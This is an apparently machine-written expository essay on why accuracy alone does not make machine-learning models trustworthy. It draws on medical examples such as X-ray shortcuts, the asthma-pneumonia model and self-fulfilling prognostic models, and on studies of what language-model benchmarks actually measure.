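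Someone who knew only the hospital could therefore make good predictions. The AUC is a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the pooled X-rays, sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Within either hospital, the same rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on patients from an outside hospital than on new patients from their own.

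*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the general pattern of models that are impressively accurate under training conditions but fail in unexpected ways in real use. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses a similar shortcut in a program that detects COVID-19, and concludes that accuracy is not enough for trust. It argues that people know something only if they form the belief for the right reasons and in a way that is robust to error. An algorithm is therefore trustworthy only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, so it must rely on the right features and work when conditions change.

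This standard suits a program that a company sells to many hospitals. A hospital may not need the standard for a program it tests and uses only on its own patients, provided it notices when its patients or equipment change.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s researchers compared several programs that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, in the hope that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma really had died less often, because doctors knew they were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that the most accurate program was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it might have learned the same pattern or similar ones that nobody could see.

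Some invented death rates show what went wrong:

| | In intensive care | On an ordinary ward | Usual practice | Deaths on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 25% | Intensive care | 5% |
| No asthma | 4% | 10% | Ordinary ward | 10% |

A model fitted to the last column correctly gives patients with asthma the lower risk. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who can do without intensive care, the death rate among patients with asthma rises from 5 to 25 per cent.

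Watson treats this as a failure of external validity. The model's predictions depend on the rule that decides who goes to intensive care, so they would fail in a hospital with a different rule, such as one where doctors rely only on the model. He also blames confounding, which isn't quite right, because intensive care is a step through which asthma affects survival, not a common cause of both. Having asthma did lower a patient's risk in these hospitals, but the claim that patients with asthma would be safe without the extra care is invalid.

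The philosopher Alex John London defends the model on similar grounds. It correctly predicts who is likely to die under standard practice, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than the usual care. In the table these are the patients without asthma, whose risk would fall from 10 to 4 per cent in intensive care. London adds that if the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This is true only if some patients with asthma were treated outside intensive care. If doctors sent all of them there, the records can't show what would have happened without it, and the 25 per cent figure has to come from medical knowledge or from other hospitals.

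### Predictions that make themselves true

When a hospital acts on a prediction, it changes the outcomes later used to judge that prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make a harmful model look better. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook because those tumours kill sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

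Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour (the numbers are invented) and the hospital used to treat them all.

| | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Without it | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Twenty more patients now die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups differ more than before and the model ranks them in the right order. Someone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

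A model can also benefit patients while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and another 100 people a 10 per cent risk. Doctors who previously treated nobody now give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its low AUC, patients would lose this benefit. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used warning system for sepsis ranked patients much less accurately than its maker had reported. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such results may need to be re-examined, since a low AUC can mean either that a model works badly or that doctors are acting on it successfully.

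Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients with a predicted survival of 40 per cent do survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20 per cent of them survive once the hospital acts on the model, so this check would reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated before and after a hospital starts to act on it, the hospital has either left treatment as it was or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not improved anyone's treatment.

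The proofs cover a simple case, in which one yes-or-no feature guides the decision and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the danger is plausible. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that guidance from the American and European drug regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital adopts a model is better than monitoring its predictions, though other changes over the same period can distort the comparison. They recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors get the model and compare outcomes for the two groups' patients. This tests the internal validity of the claim that using the model helps.

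### The Justification Deficit

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a score for the gap between a true prediction and a justified one. The score, called the Justification Deficit, measures how much a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features.

To see roughly what such a score measures, suppose two networks are each 95 per cent confident that an X-ray shows COVID-19. A researcher then replaces the marker on the image with the kind another hospital uses, as in the earlier study of X-ray markers. One network's confidence falls to 60 per cent and the other's to 94. The first network has a much larger deficit, even though the two may be equally accurate on held-out images from the original hospitals. The researcher could average these falls over all of a network's confident predictions.

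*Beyond Accuracy* reports that high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit on two benchmarks with a known causal structure. It adds that standard training routinely sacrifices justification for predictive performance. The claim that accuracy is not enough for explanation therefore extends to trust, since a model can be right without its users having good grounds to believe it.

The proposal requires someone to say which features are irrelevant. This is easy when researchers know the causal structure or when the feature is a marker on an X-ray, but the relevance of many features of brain activity is in dispute. A low deficit also doesn't show whether the label is valid. The insurer's model could predict cost entirely from illness and access to care, both real causes of cost. Its deficit would then be zero, but it would still exclude everyone with poor access.

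An earlier proposal, *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019), bases justification on the training data instead. Its motivation is that a single mistake can do irreparable damage even if a model performs very well on average. A prediction counts as justified if similar training examples support it, and otherwise the program answers "I don't know". This would help with an unusual patient, but not with the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because the records contained many patients with asthma who survived.

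### What benchmarks of language models measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Language model developers report benchmark scores as measures of safety or of abilities such as reasoning. Even if every question is labelled correctly, the total score may not measure what its name suggests.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence for construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

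The choice of questions can undermine a benchmark even when every answer is right. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. But models score markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Whether the scores measure "logical reasoning" in general is also less clear.

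When two of the reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, at about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. The review therefore shows how seldom researchers check what their benchmarks measure, rather than how many benchmarks are invalid.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They adapted a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree more than those of benchmarks that measure different things (discriminant validity).

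Benchmarks of reasoning agreed with benchmarks of knowledge about as well as with one another, so they don't seem to measure separate abilities. Benchmarks of safety concepts such as bias often agreed weakly or gave opposite rankings. Desai and colleagues also sorted benchmarks by answer format into multiple choice, free answers that had to match a label exactly, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

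BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how a score can measure the wrong thing. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that associates strength with men may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. A developer could therefore raise this score by improving a model's reasoning without reducing its biases. It is often the only bias score that companies report for a new commercial model.

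Desai and colleagues did not control for any general ability that helps with almost every task, and such an ability could make reasoning and knowledge look alike. Bias benchmarks may also agree only weakly because "bias" covers several different things, each of which some benchmark measures well.

A brain score is also a benchmark, and sentence position raised language models' brain scores much as reasoning raises scores on BBQ. Neuroscientists could use Desai's test to check whether different measures of similarity to the brain correlate more with one another than with a model's size or general ability.

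### The case for trusting what has been tested

London argues that medicine has good reason to trust accurate systems that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and after half a century of using lithium they are still unsure why it stabilises mood. Confidence in mechanisms, by contrast, has harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but a trial ended early because people who took them developed the disease more often than people who did not.

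He also points out that doctors' own judgments are opaque. They weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and history in ways they can't fully explain, and two equally qualified doctors may disagree. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes the same point about science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had argued that researchers who classify data with an opaque program can't take informed responsibility for its choices. Peters replies that human classifiers can't guarantee that they use only the relevant features either, because irrelevant ones can influence them unconsciously.

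If an opaque model detects more cancers than a transparent one, a rule that favours transparent models will lead to more deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He proposes instead that regulators approve each system only for the tasks in which tests have shown that it works.

This is a strong argument against requiring a mechanism, but a much weaker one for trusting accuracy on recorded data. People trust aspirin because of trials and long experience of what happens when patients take it. A randomised trial of a drug has internal validity even if nobody knows how the drug works. The equivalent evidence for a predictive model would be a trial of what happens when doctors use it. London himself recommends that researchers compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals adopt it, and van Amsterdam and colleagues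 agree.

The philosophical version of London's position is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most people can't say how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light. Duran (2023) applies this view to algorithms in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. On this account, we are justified in believing an algorithm's output, even if nobody has traced what happens inside it, when we have identified suitable "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm, such as methods of validation and the way the work integrates existing knowledge.

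In law, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Explainability*. They argue that regulators rely too heavily on explanations, which can mislead people and make them trust bad advice. They want regulators to put more weight on validation by independent bodies, both before and after a system comes into use. They call a system "valid" if tests have shown that its outputs are reliable and consistent, which is closer to accuracy and external validity than to construct validity.

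Reliabilists still have to say what a process is reliable at. The insurer's model, for example, predicts cost reliably but illness badly. Duran's indicators could include evidence that the label fits its purpose and that the conditions of use match those of the tests. With this evidence included, reliabilism answers most of the objections in this section, but it then requires construct and external validity as well as accuracy.

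### Which uses need only accuracy

In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, gives an example of a useful prediction without a causal basis. A model that predicted deaths in hospital relied on signs such as a visit from a priest. The visit doesn't cause the death, so preventing it wouldn't save the patient. But if the model is right nine times out of ten when it predicts death within 24 hours, staff know when to call the family. By then it is usually too late for treatment, so knowing the cause of death would not help them. The model would presumably score badly on the Justification Deficit, but staff would be wrong to ignore its predictions.

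Accuracy is enough here because the label is death itself, which is what the family needs to know about, and because calling the family is right whatever the cause. Choosing patients for treatment is different because the aim is to change the outcome. If Y is survival, the benefit of treating a patient is P(Y | do(treat)) − P(Y | do(don't treat)). A prediction of survival doesn't give this difference. In the radiotherapy example, the benefit is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, so ranking patients by predicted survival puts them in the wrong order.

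| Use of the model | Is the label what matters? | Does the user need to know what an action would change? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a dying patient's family | Yes | No |
| Moving a cursor by brain activity | Yes, if the label is the intended movement | No |
| Enrolling the sickest patients in a programme | Not if the label is cost | No, unless the aim is to enrol those it would help most |
| Deciding who gets radiotherapy | Only in part, since side effects matter too | Yes |
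| Saying what a brain area does | Often uncertain | Yes |

Even uses that need no causal knowledge need some external validity, because a model has to be accurate where and when people use it. If a hospital began to offer every patient a visit from a priest, the visits would stop predicting death. Staff would have to notice this and retest the model, and they are more likely to notice if they know what the model relies on.

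People affected by decisions about bail, loans or housing may want to challenge them. Shah thinks explanations are often unnecessary in medicine, but says the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone these things. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people in such cases need to understand why a decision is correct, which is different from being able to inspect the algorithm. A bank could publish every weight in its model without giving an applicant any reason to think the weights were right.

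Explanations can also lead people to trust a model too much. Stanford HAI describes experiments in which Microsoft researchers asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. For unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the model's calculations were more likely to accept its mistakes than people who saw only its answer. The calculations showed how the model had reached a price, but not whether the same weights applied to such apartments.
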